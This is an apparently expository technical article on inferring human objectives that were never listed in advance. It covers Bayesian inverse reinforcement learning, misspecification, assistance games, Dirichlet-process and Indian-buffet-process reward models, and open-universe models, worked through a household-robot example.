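# Bayesian Nonparametrics and Unknown-Object Models for Inferring Unknown Objectives

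## Inferring an objective that is not on the list

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone wants from what they do. The person's objective is usually represented as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world or each action. The person tries to make the sum of these numbers over time large. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list uses that range from helicopter manoeuvres to predicting taxi drivers' routes. Bayesian methods for IRL start with a set of candidate objectives and shift probability among them as evidence comes in. If the true objective is not in the set, no amount of evidence can give it any probability. Statisticians and AI researchers have built several tools for problems in which nobody knows beforehand how many things there are, which raises the question of how far those tools help when the unknown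 things are objectives.

A robot assistant in a house with several residents, for example, might get few instructions and try to help by watching what people do. Early one evening, a resident comes home to dirty dishes and a cold stove, and can either wash the dishes or start cooking. The designers gave the assistant two candidate objectives for such a resident, a tidy kitchen and an early dinner.

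### Updating on what a resident does

Before it observes anything, the assistant has a prior, which is a probability for each objective in its hypothesis space, the set of objectives to which it can assign probability. It also needs a likelihood, the probability that a resident with a given objective would act as this one did. The assistant multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each objective and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, its probabilities after the observation.

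The likelihood calls for a theory of how people choose. The standard one comes from Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the person tries to maximise total reward and chooses in the same manner throughout, so that each action counts as separate evidence. Better actions are then exponentially more likely:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\eta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\eta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

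Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward, under reward function $R$, if the person takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. The number $\eta$ expresses how reliably the person picks good actions. The person chooses at random when $\eta$ is zero and almost always takes the best action when $\eta$ is very large. Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still relies on it.

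Take $\eta = 1$ and some invented values for the evening in the kitchen:

| Objective | Q(wash up) | Q(cook) | P(wash up) | P(cook) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy kitchen | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Early dinner | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The resident washes up. If the assistant began with even odds, its posterior for the tidy kitchen is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. If the resident washes up again the next evening, the posterior rises to 0.91.

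Ramachandran and Amir considered more than two hypotheses. Each one assigns a reward to every state, and they drew samples from the posterior because they could not calculate it directly. They also proved that, to minimize expected loss, an agent that must now act for the person should plan as though the posterior mean were the true reward function. After two evenings, the assistant would therefore plan for a reward that gives tidiness a weight of 90% and dinner 10%.

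### When the true objective is missing

The support of a prior is the set of possibilities it does not rule out, including those it can approximate arbitrarily closely. The support is just the two items for the assistant's list. It is every number for a bell curve over some quantity, even though each number has probability zero.

Support matters because of posterior consistency, which means that the posterior concentrates on the truth as data accumulate. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) uses a formal version, in which the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of the truth must approach one. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that this happens for every truth outside a set to which the prior gives probability zero. Someone who trusts the prior can ignore that set, but it includes any objective that nobody listed, so Doob's theorem does not guarantee that the posterior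 will concentrate on such an objective.

Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem instead puts the condition on the prior's support. It measures how far a hypothesis is from the truth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over observations drawn from the true distribution, of the log of the ratio between an observation's true probability and its probability under the hypothesis. Roughly, the posterior is consistent at the truth if the prior gives positive probability to every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of it. The theorem concerns the distribution of the observations, and *Bayesian Deep Generative Models for Multiplex Networks with Multiscale Overlapping Clusters* (2024) notes that recovering this distribution does not guarantee recovering the parameters behind it. This gap matters for objectives too. For the assistant, the distribution is how often a resident washes up, and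 the parameter is what the resident wants.

A model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses is exactly true. Suppose the resident cares about neither tidiness nor dinner, but wants quiet because a baby is sleeping in the next room. Washing up by hand scores 0.85 higher than frying on this objective, so under the same formula, the resident washes up on 70% of evenings. Over twenty evenings, the assistant sees the resident wash up fourteen times and cook six times. Each evening of washing up multiplies the odds for the tidy kitchen by about 3.3, and each evening of cooking divides them by about 6.1. The odds end up near 300 to 1 for the tidy kitchen, so the assistant starts vacuuming, even though the resident wants quiet.

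Neither hypothesis predicted anything like 70%, but Bayes' rule doesn't penalise that because it only compares the listed hypotheses with one another. More data makes the problem worse. After fifty evenings in the same proportion, the odds in favour of tidiness pass a million to one. In general, the posterior over a finite list concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, provided one hypothesis is uniquely closest. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives this result, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a version for much richer models. In the kitchen, the divergences are 0.12 for tidiness and 0.40 for dinner, so the posterior concentrates on tidiness. It does so because tidiness better predicts who touches the dishes, which isn't evidence of how the resident feels about vacuum cleaners.

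### Assistance games

So far the assistant only watches. In an assistance game it also acts, alongside a person who can take its ignorance into account. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game with a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how states change, and a set Θ of reward parameters. At the start, a parameter θ is drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the person sees θ. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on θ. So if the person wants coffee, the assistant's aim is to get it for them, not to want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the assistant can play its part in an optimal pair of strategies knowing only the current state and its own posterior over θ.

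One of their examples shows why the person may choose an action to inform the machine, even if another action has more immediate value. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, then the machine makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the person, and one of each item is worth 1.00. But if the person makes two staples, a machine that starts from a uniform prior and assumes the person just made the most valuable pair will infer a strong preference for staples. It will then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each item would be worth 50. So the person should give up 0.02 and make one of each, if the machine will infer from this that the person values the two items about equally.

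Teaching of this kind works only for objectives that the prior already covers. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, studied a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes. At one point, placing a block on the side is the person's only good move towards the first shape, but one of two equally good moves towards the second. If the robot's prior for the first shape is $b$, its posterior after seeing that move can't exceed $2b/(1+b)$, however rational it assumes the person is. When $b$ is below one third, this bound is below one half, so a person who wants the first shape gets the second whatever they do. Their remedy is a robot that treats the move as a deliberate signal, which raises the bound. The remedy fails at $b = 0$, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior is also zero. Letting the person change their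 mind doesn't help either. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a new preference in every round, but always one from a set of fixed size.

### A large list is still a list

The obvious response is to make the list enormous. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does this in an assistance game based on Minecraft, in which the person sees a blueprint of a house and the assistant doesn't. The game has about $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location in the grid, and a search procedure plans with those predictions, so the assistant never has to enumerate the goals. It also worked on houses that were not in its training data. In a study with sixteen people, participants needed significantly fewer actions with its help than alone.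 They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant.

That is an advance in scale, but every one of the $10^{400}$ goals is still an arrangement of ten block types (one of them air) in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. The reward counts correct changes to the grid regardless of which player makes them, so none of these goals can represent a player's wish to lay the roof personally. An infinite set of objectives can also leave some out. The paperclip game has a continuum of objectives, but none of them involves thumbtacks.

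Laidlaw and colleagues also found a problem with the likelihood, the other half of the model. They used cross-entropy to measure how badly simulated builders predicted each action of real ones. An approximately Boltzmann-rational builder scored about 12, and a builder trained to imitate people scored about 2. An assistant can thus have the right objective on its list and still be misspecified, because its likelihood does not match how people act.

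Some recent systems generate candidate goals during inference. Tan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, modelled how people guess which word someone is spelling with lettered blocks. Their model proposes words from the statistics of subgoals that occur together, then uses Bayes' rule to weigh each proposal against the moves so far. It predicted human guesses better than exact inference over hundreds of goals did, with a fraction of the computation. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a similar idea to build a cooking robot. A large language model proposes dishes that fit what the person has said and done, and adds or drops dishes as the cooking continues.

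These systems don't need a list of objectives written in advance, which is very useful in a kitchen. But any objective the proposer leaves out gets zero probability, and this affects when the robot asks for help. In Ghose and colleagues' system, the robot asks a question when the entropy of its beliefs (how evenly they spread over the candidates) exceeds a penalty for interrupting. This entropy covers only the proposed dishes, so if the language model proposes three pastas and one is much more probable than the others, entropy is low and the robot doesn't ask, even if the water on the stove is for a hot-water bottle.

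### Three kinds of incompleteness

A list of objectives can fall short in different ways, and a tool that repairs one may do nothing for another.

The assistant may know the form of an objective without knowing how many objectives there are. For example, every resident may trade off tidiness, meal times and cost with different weights. If the assistant can't tell who left which traces in the kitchen, the evidence might reflect two sets of weights or five. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) reviews methods for this problem. One, by Babes and others, groups demonstrations by the reward function behind them but needs the number of groups beforehand. Choi and Kim removed that requirement with a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows unlimited distinct reward functions and lets several demonstrations share one. The same problem arises when a single person's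 day divides into an unknown number of subgoals.

An assistant may also be unsure whether two requests express the same objective. Suppose a resident asks it to leave the hall light on, and a week later someone else leaves a note on the fridge saying the stairs are too dark. These requests may express two objectives, or they may both express the objective that nobody should fall. If there is one objective, a lamp on the landing may satisfy both requests, and evidence about either request is evidence about the other. If the hall light was for a daughter who comes home late, the lamp won't help her. Open-universe models, whose possible worlds differ in which objects exist and how many there are, can represent this uncertainty directly.

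Some objectives are missing from the list because the model cannot express them. Many IRL methods build each reward function as a weighted sum of features that the designer supplies; the helicopter work used 24. Arora and Doshi point out that accuracy depends on whether those features cover what the person cares about. If the assistant's features are dirt, clutter and meal times, no weighting of them can represent a wish for quiet, so adding more reward functions over the same features wouldn't help. If the designers had included noise level as a feature, the wish for quiet might still have been missing from the list, but a longer list could have included it.

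A model can include the right features and still be unable to represent the objective. In the standard setting that *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes, reward depends only on the current state, so it cannot capture a wish that the cat get one meal a day rather than two unless the state records past meals. *The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further, objecting that assistance games represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has but assume that the person has one. A universal prior, which gives every computable hypothesis some probability, addresses the problem of missing features much better than it addresses this objection.

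There are four competing views on how an agent should represent objectives that nobody listed. The first uses a Dirichlet process to draw reward functions from an unlimited supply. The second treats objectives as objects whose number and identity the agent has to infer. The third places a universal prior over all computable objectives. The fourth holds that any hypothesis space will leave something out and that the agent should expect this. The views differ on whether an agent can learn the number of objectives, whether behaviour reveals the true one, and whether reserving probability for unforeseen objectives makes an agent cautious.

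## Dirichlet processes and an unlimited number of reward functions

One response to an incomplete list of objectives is to avoid fixing its length in advance. Suppose the kitchen assistant has records of a hundred evenings that don't identify which resident acted on each. If its designers have it fit one reward function to all of them, the result will average a tidy resident with a hungry one and describe neither accurately. If it fits a separate reward function to every evening, each will be based on only a few choices. If the designers choose a number in between, they have to guess it before seeing the records.

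The number of objectives a household has is a fact about the household, so an agent should infer it from the same evidence as the objectives themselves rather than fix it in advance. Evenings should share a reward function when one explains them all, and the agent should add a new one when the existing ones explain an evening badly. In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of assuming the wrong number, using simulated grid worlds with between one and six true reward functions. Versions of their method that always used two or five reward functions imitated the demonstrators worse when that number was too low or too high. Versions that inferred the number were less sensitive to the true number.

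### Building a Dirichlet process

A Dirichlet process is a prior over probability distributions. In IRL, each distribution $G$ gives the share of demonstrations that comes from each reward function. The process draws each new reward function from a distribution $H$, called the base measure, and the concentration parameter α controls how readily new ones appear.

One way to construct $G$ starts with a stick of length one. Break off a random fraction and assign that piece to a reward function drawn from the base measure. Then break off a random fraction of what remains, assign it to another draw, and carry on forever. If $\beta_k$ is the fraction broken off at step $k$, the share of the $k$-th reward function is

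$$\pi_k = \beta_k \prod_{l<k} (1-\beta_l), \qquad \beta_k \sim \text{Beta}(1, \alpha)$$

This Beta distribution has a mean of 1/(1 + α). When α = 1, the expected shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so a few reward functions account for most demonstrations. When α = 5, the expected shares start at 1/6 and shrink more slowly, so many more reward functions have a noticeable share.

Even if the base measure is continuous and never produces the same reward function twice, $G$ puts its weight on separate points, so two draws from $G$ can be identical. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, say that Dirichlet processes are useful for clustering because of this property. Demonstrations that share a reward function form a cluster.

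They also give the formal definition. Divide the space of reward functions into any regions $X_1, \dots, X_r$. Then $G$ comes from a Dirichlet process if the shares of these regions satisfy

$$(G(X_1), \dots, G(X_r)) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha H(X_1), \dots, \alpha H(X_r))$$

The Dirichlet distribution on the right is a distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. On average, a region's share under $G$ equals its share under the base measure. Updating on draws from $G$ adds $n_j$, the number of draws that fell in region $X_j$, to that region's parameter. The base measure therefore has the same influence as α imaginary observations spread over the space.

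In practice, an agent doesn't need to construct $G$. It can use a rule for the next observation that averages over every possible $G$, known as the Chinese restaurant process because statisticians explain it with customers who choose tables in a restaurant. A customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people there, or starts a new table with probability proportional to α. If $n$ customers have already sat down, $n_k$ of them at table $k$, then

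$$P(\text{table } k) = \frac{n_k}{n+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new table}) = \frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}$$

Bighashdel and colleagues derive the rule from a finite model with $K$ components. If each component starts with α/$K$ imaginary observations, the next observation comes from component $k$ with probability $(n_k + \alpha/K)/(n+\alpha)$. As $K$ grows without limit, α/$K$ shrinks to zero and the probabilities of the components already in use add up to $n/(n+\alpha)$. The remaining $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$ is the model's novelty probability, the probability that the next observation comes from a component that has not produced any yet.

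For example, set α = 1 and suppose the assistant has assigned six evenings to a tidy-kitchen reward and three to an early-dinner reward. Before the tenth evening, its probabilities are 0.6 for tidiness, 0.3 for dinner and 0.1 for something new. Suppose the resident then makes a long series of choices that has a probability of 0.001 under the tidy-kitchen reward, 0.0001 under the early-dinner reward, and 0.02 on average under reward functions drawn from the base measure. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities and rescaling gives a 76% probability that the evening came from a new reward function. The average of 0.02 includes many reward functions that fit the evening very badly, so the assistant doesn't open a new cluster just because some reward function would fit better.

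### How fast the number of clusters grows

The $i$-th observation opens a new cluster with probability α/(α + i − 1), whatever happened before. The expected number of clusters after $n$ observations is the sum of these probabilities:

$$E[K_n] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+i-1}$$

When α = 1, the expected number of clusters after n observations is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which is about 5.2 for 100 observations and 9.8 for 10,000. This number grows roughly logarithmically, so the second hundred evenings should add far fewer new objectives than the first.

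That may be too slow for some households. People have a few lasting habits, but they also have a long tail of wishes that come up once, such as keeping the oven free for a neighbour's cake. The Pitman–Yor process, named after the probabilists Jim Pitman and Marc Yor, allows for this with a discount $d$ between zero and one. An existing cluster attracts the next observation in proportion to $n_k - d$, and a new cluster attracts it in proportion to $\alpha + dK$, where $K$ is the number of clusters so far. Every cluster that opens therefore makes another one more likely than it would otherwise be. Setting $d$ to zero gives back the Dirichlet process. With a positive discount, the expected number of clusters grows like $n^d$:

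| Observations | Dirichlet, α = 1 | Dirichlet, α = 5 | Pitman–Yor, α = 1, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 15.7 | 20.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 27.0 | 69.4 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 38.5 | 224 |

After 10,000 observations, the novelty probability is about 0.01% for the Dirichlet process with α = 1, and averages about 1.1% for this Pitman–Yor process. These figures follow from the priors alone, so choosing between the two priors means making an assumption about how often people come up with new objectives.

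### Choi and Kim's method

Choi and Kim (2012) introduced the Dirichlet process to IRL in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*. They considered a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) from an unknown number of people, with no labels showing who produced which. Their model, DPM-BIRL, assumes the data arose in three steps. First, the restaurant rule assigns each trajectory to a cluster. Second, each cluster gets a reward function from the base measure, with a separate weight drawn for every feature, for instance from a bell curve. Third, the person acts on that reward function according to Ramachandran and Amir's Boltzmann-rational formula. The reward function may differ between trajectories but stays the same within one.

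Like Ramachandran and Amir, Choi and Kim draw samples from the posterior. They use a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes random changes and accepts or rejects each one so that, in the long run, it visits each possibility in proportion to its posterior probability. Their sampler alternates between two kinds of change:

1. For each trajectory, it proposes a cluster using the restaurant rule. If the proposal is a new cluster, it draws a reward function for that cluster from the base measure. It always accepts a proposal that explains the trajectory at least as well as the current reward function does. If the proposal makes the trajectory only a tenth as probable, it accepts with probability 0.1.
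2. For each cluster, it moves the reward function slightly in the direction that raises its posterior probability, adds some random noise, and decides whether to keep the result.

A cluster disappears when its last trajectory moves to another cluster. The number of clusters can therefore rise and fall during the run, and the share of samples with a given number of clusters estimates the posterior probability of that number. New clusters are hard to start, however, because a random draw from the base measure must explain some trajectory fairly well before the second step can improve it, and such draws become rare when there are many features.

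The model also supplies a prior for the next trajectory. After $M$ trajectories, of which $n_k$ belong to cluster $k$ with reward function $r_k$, the prior for the new reward function $r$ is

$$P(r) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+M}\,H(r) + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{\alpha+M}\,\delta(r - r_k)$$

Here δ denotes a point mass on a known reward function. The fixed-number method by Babes and others could only represent a newcomer as a blend of the reward functions it had already learned, whereas DPM-BIRL can infer a new reward function for the newcomer.

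To calculate the newcomer's expected reward function quickly, Choi and Kim replace the base measure with the single reward function that has the highest posterior probability given the new trajectory alone. This shortcut tends to overestimate the probability of a new objective, because that reward function usually explains the trajectory far better than reward functions drawn from the base measure do on average. On the tenth evening in the kitchen, if the best new reward function gave the resident's choices a probability of 0.5, the shortcut would raise the probability of a new objective from 76% to 99%.

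### What the experiments found

Choi and Kim first tested the method on an eight-by-eight grid with three true reward functions, each a set of weights on sixteen square regions. With few trajectories per agent, clustering was poor and the method did no better than fitting a reward function to each trajectory separately. With more trajectories, it outperformed both separate fitting and the fixed-number method, whether that method was allowed up to three, six or nine clusters.

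They then simulated three drivers on a three-lane highway. One liked to drive fast in the left lane without colliding, another liked to drive fast in the right lane without colliding, and the last liked to drive slowly and hit other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories of forty steps. Choi and Kim measured value loss, which is how much reward a driver would forgo by following the behaviour that is best for the inferred reward function instead of the true one. They averaged the results over ten sets of data:

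| Method | Clusters found | Value loss | Value loss on new trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward per trajectory | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Fixed number, up to 3 | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| Fixed number, up to 6 | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| DPM-BIRL, uniform base measure | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| DPM-BIRL, normal base measure | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Most of the gap between losses of 0.36 and 4.53 reflects how well the two methods search, rather than the benefit of leaving the number of clusters open. The method that scored 4.53 had the correct number, but it got stuck in poor solutions, often with two drivers in one cluster. It did much better with room for six clusters. Separate fitting is a fairer comparison, and pooling evidence from similar trajectories reduces its loss from 0.52 to about 0.36, a smaller but real gain.

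In a test on the game *Mario Bros*, four players with different styles supplied three trajectories each, and DPM-BIRL found five clusters. It put one of the coin collector's trajectories with the expert's, and it split the trajectories of the player who liked killing enemies into two clusters. These two clusters had the same positive weight for killing enemies, but the weight for coins was −1.00 in one and −0.42 in the other. Whether they represent one objective or two depends on how large a difference matters, and the Dirichlet process has no setting for that.

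Arora and colleagues took a different approach, combining reward inference and clustering in a single optimisation problem with a term that favours concentrating the demonstrations in few clusters. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that sorts onions either by picking up and inspecting each one or by rolling several to check them quickly. The method found two clusters in most runs and one in a few. A robot using the reward function that the method learned for rolling put half of the blemished onions in the bin, compared with 42% for DPM-BIRL and 66% for the demonstrator.

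### Several objectives in one demonstration

Choi and Kim assume that a person pursues one reward function throughout a trajectory. A resident who comes home, feeds the cat, cooks and then goes back to lock the front door fits that assumption poorly. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) applies a nonparametric mixture to the steps inside a demonstration. The method divides the observations into groups and explains each group with a very simple reward function that amounts to a subgoal, such as reaching a particular state. It can handle a task that begins and ends in the same state, where methods that fit one reward function to the whole demonstration fail.

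This allows simpler reward functions but uses more of them. A designer can describe a whole evening with an unlimited number of simple subgoals instead of one elaborate formula. However, a subgoal may reveal little about why the person wanted it. "Reach the front door" predicts the resident's next few steps, but the assistant could not infer from it that a smart lock would do as well.

Not all later methods leave the number of reward functions open. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) also lets intentions change during a demonstration, but spreads each step over a fixed number of them. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) say that Bayesian nonparametric methods have had little use in continuous spaces such as robot control because of the computation they require. Their alternative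 infers the number by grouping trajectories first. A neural network represents each trajectory as a point, an algorithm finds communities of nearby points, and the system then infers a reward function for each community. This avoids the computationally intensive sampling, but because it groups trajectories by behaviour, two residents who both want a tidy kitchen could end up in different clusters if one washes up at once and the other loads the dishwasher at midnight.

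### An unlimited number of features

A Dirichlet process assigns each demonstration to exactly one reward function. When the unknown is how many freely combinable properties there are, such as the features that make up a single reward function, the usual tool is the Indian buffet process. In this process, customers choose dishes from an endless buffet. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, averaging $\alpha$. The $i$-th customer takes each previously sampled dish $j$ with probability $\zeta_j/i$, where $\zeta_j$ is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then a random number of new dishes, averaging $\alpha/i$. Each customer can therefore have several dishes, whereas a customer in the Chinese restaurant process sits at only one table.

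*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) uses this process to build features. An expert supplies a set of atomic features, each true or false in a given state. The method combines these into composite features using "and" and "not", and infers the number of composites and their weights. In the restaurant story, the atomic features are the customers and the composites are the dishes.

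Choi and Kim's main test used a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. Each atomic feature indicated whether the nearest object of a given colour was within a given distance. The true reward was +1 within three cells of the first colour and two cells of the second, −2 within three cells of the first colour but not within two of the second, and zero elsewhere. In the example they report, their method learned four composite features, while a rival method, FIRL, produced 21. Two of the four exactly match the two conditions in the true rule. The other two involve a third colour that has no effect on the true reward.

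The method also did well on real behaviour. On data from 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis, it predicted 86.3% of turns correctly, compared with 85.0% for a Bayesian method that used the atomic features unchanged and 77.1% for always taking the shortest path. Some of its features are easy to understand. For example, it learned that drivers dislike hard left turns and, on motorways, avoid most turns except the soft right of an exit ramp.

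The method can only combine the atomic features it is given, which in this experiment described road type, speed limit, number of lanes, one-way streets and the angle of each turn. The Indian buffet process can combine them in ways that nobody wrote down, but $M$ atomic features allow at most $3^M$ composites, since each feature can appear, appear negated or be absent. None of these composites can represent a driver's wish to pass a café with a clean toilet, because no atomic feature describes cafés.

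### A parallel sampler in 2026

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) built a new version of DPM-BIRL, fourteen years after the original, and tried to speed it up by spreading the work over several processors. Their test world is a ten-by-ten grid in which sixteen yes-or-no features describe the colours of nearby objects. They started with two types of demonstrator, one that sought red objects and avoided blue ones, and one that did the opposite. Each type supplied ten trajectories.

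With α = 5, the prior expectation for twenty trajectories is about 8.5 clusters. But after 500 sweeps through the data, the sampler had settled on two clusters and grouped every trajectory correctly, for an adjusted Rand index of 1 (random grouping scores about 0). When Katupilla and Lakshminath varied α in runs of 300 sweeps, the sampler found three or four clusters every time and scored between 0.46 and 0.67. They conclude that it needs more sweeps to escape an intermediate solution. But their successful run had already reached two clusters by about sweep 250, so the random starting point may matter as much as the length of the run.

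Perfect grouping also did not mean that the sampler had found the right rewards for either type of demonstrator. Katupilla and Lakshminath scaled the true and inferred weight vectors to length one and measured the distance between them. The distance averaged 1.355, close to the 1.414 between perpendicular vectors of length one. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the sampler accurately recovered the weights that mattered.

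Adding a third type, drawn to black objects and away from green ones, lowered the grouping score to 0.58. Changing α didn't help. The score fell partly because the grid contained no blue objects, so "seek blue, avoid red" amounted to "avoid red", and those paths overlapped with the third type's. Katupilla and Lakshminath searched twenty random grids, found one that contained all three colours, and got a score of 0.48 on it. They write that the sampler identifies three clusters in all runs, but also that on this grid it found three only briefly and then kept merging two of them. These statements contradict each other, and the second fits better with their explanation that the types behaved too similarly to tell apart.

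Using eight processors cut the running time from 41 seconds to 9, but the grouping score fell from 0.80 to 0.14. Each processor adjusted its own copy of the reward functions, and the program that merged the results treated copies as different clusters if they differed by more than a millionth. With sixteen processors, it reported sixteen to eighteen clusters when there were two, so the number of "objectives" in the output partly reflected the number of processors. Katupilla and Lakshminath note that a better merging step should fix this.

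### Groups of users

The same question arises when a company trains a language model on the judgements of many people. The company usually shows people two responses to a prompt, asks which is better, and fits one reward function to all the answers. If people want different things, that reward function describes an average that may not match what any of them wants.

The clearest recent use of a Dirichlet process for preferences is in a statistics paper, *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli, 2026), which groups people by how they rank things. In a Mallows model, each group has a consensus ranking, and the probability of a person's ranking falls exponentially with its distance from that consensus. The paper places a Dirichlet process over the groups, with a base measure that makes every possible consensus ranking equally likely.

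They simulated a hundred people in three groups, who ranked thirty items but revealed only part of their rankings. Their method found three groups in 93% of simulations when people gave their top few items, and in 87% when people compared random pairs. The older approach, which fits models with different numbers of groups and looks for a bend in a graph of how well they fit, found three in 57% and 33% of simulations, respectively. The concentration parameter was only 0.025, which gives a prior expectation of about 1.1 groups, so the evidence for three had to come from the data. On real film ratings from 206 people, the method put about 98% of its posterior probability on two groups, whereas the graph was consistent with two, six or eight.

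In the simulations, Zuccato and colleagues calculated how often each pair of people shared a cluster and derived a single grouping from those frequencies. They did this instead of taking the number of groups directly from the posterior, because that number is often too high.

Recent work on language models more often fixes the number of reward functions in advance. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved that if groups of users disagree, a single reward function has an error that no amount of model capacity can remove. Their system learns several reward functions, with the number set by the designer, and weights them according to the prompt. They found that performance stays fairly stable as the number increases. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) chose to divide 21 annotators into two groups.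 The groups' reward models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, against 52.1% for one model trained on everyone. All three results are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence for two groups or any other number.

Some researchers have dropped groups. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, worked on simulated control tasks such as driving and reaching. Their system extracts directions along which people's preferences vary, then represents each new user as a mixture of those directions, weighted according to the user's answers to a few questions. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also allows a continuous range of users.

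This is a serious alternative to clustering, because a Dirichlet process mixture of reward functions assumes that many people share exactly the same reward function. If residents' weights on tidiness vary smoothly from person to person, there is no true number of clusters, and the number inferred will depend on α and the amount of data. Clusters can still be a useful approximation, since they let an assistant use evidence from similar people to infer what one person wants.

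### What the base measure leaves out

A Dirichlet process can introduce any number of reward functions, but each one comes from the base measure. If the base measure gives a region of objectives zero probability, that region's Dirichlet parameter is zero, so its share under every possible $G$ is also zero. Observations add to a region's parameter only when draws fall in it, and none will fall in this one. Evidence therefore cannot raise the region's probability above zero, just as it cannot for an objective with zero prior probability on a finite list.

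In practice, the base measure usually covers weights on a fixed set of features. The highway experiment used six features, and Katupilla and Lakshminath's grid used sixteen. Bighashdel and colleagues replaced weighted sums with neural networks, which can learn a rule such as "at least five of the surrounding cells are blue", but the networks still receive only the features the designer supplies. Each reward function in MiCRo is a weighted sum of the outputs of a frozen language model, and the rewards in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* depend on a "shared, known feature representation". Even the base measure of Zuccato and colleagues, which includes every possible ranking of fifty films, doesn't cover rankings that include any other film.

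In the kitchen example, the resident wants quiet for a sleeping baby and washes up on 70% of evenings. Suppose the designers replace the two-item list with a Dirichlet process whose base measure covers every weighting of tidiness and dinner. A reward function with 62% of its weight on tidiness and 38% on dinner gives washing up the same lead of 0.85 over cooking as the wish for quiet does, so it predicts the resident's behaviour perfectly with a single cluster. With the old list, a designer who checked the predictions could have noticed that neither objective fitted. That check would not reveal a problem with the more flexible model, and the assistant still starts vacuuming although the resident wants quiet.

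## Open-universe languages and objectives as unknown objects

In a Dirichlet process mixture, an objective is a set of weights that some evenings share. The assistant can add any number of these sets, but none can represent that the wish for quiet belongs to the baby's mother, that it concerns one bedroom, or that it ends when the baby wakes up. To represent such facts, the second view of unlisted objectives treats objectives as objects with attributes, owners and relations to one another. An agent's model should therefore cover which objectives exist, how many there are, and which observations concern the same one.

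The view is strongest where these relations decide what the agent should do. When a resident moves out, the assistant should drop that person's wishes and keep everyone else's. A wish for quiet and a wish for clean floors can conflict on the same evening, whereas Choi and Kim's model assigns the whole evening to one reward function. Some wishes exist before anybody has acted on or mentioned them, and a model that counts objectives can give those a probability too.

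### Worlds that differ in what they contain

Most databases assume that different names refer to different things, and that nothing exists beyond the things they name. Languages that make these assumptions are called closed-universe, and those that drop them are called open-universe. In an example from *Unifying Logic and Probability* (Russell, 2015), a database records Bill as the father of William and Junior. In a closed-universe language, this means Bill has exactly two children. In an open-universe language, William and Junior might be the same person and Bill might have other children, so he could have any number of children from one upwards. An open-universe probability model defines a probability distribution over possible worlds that differ in which objects exist and in which object each name refers to.

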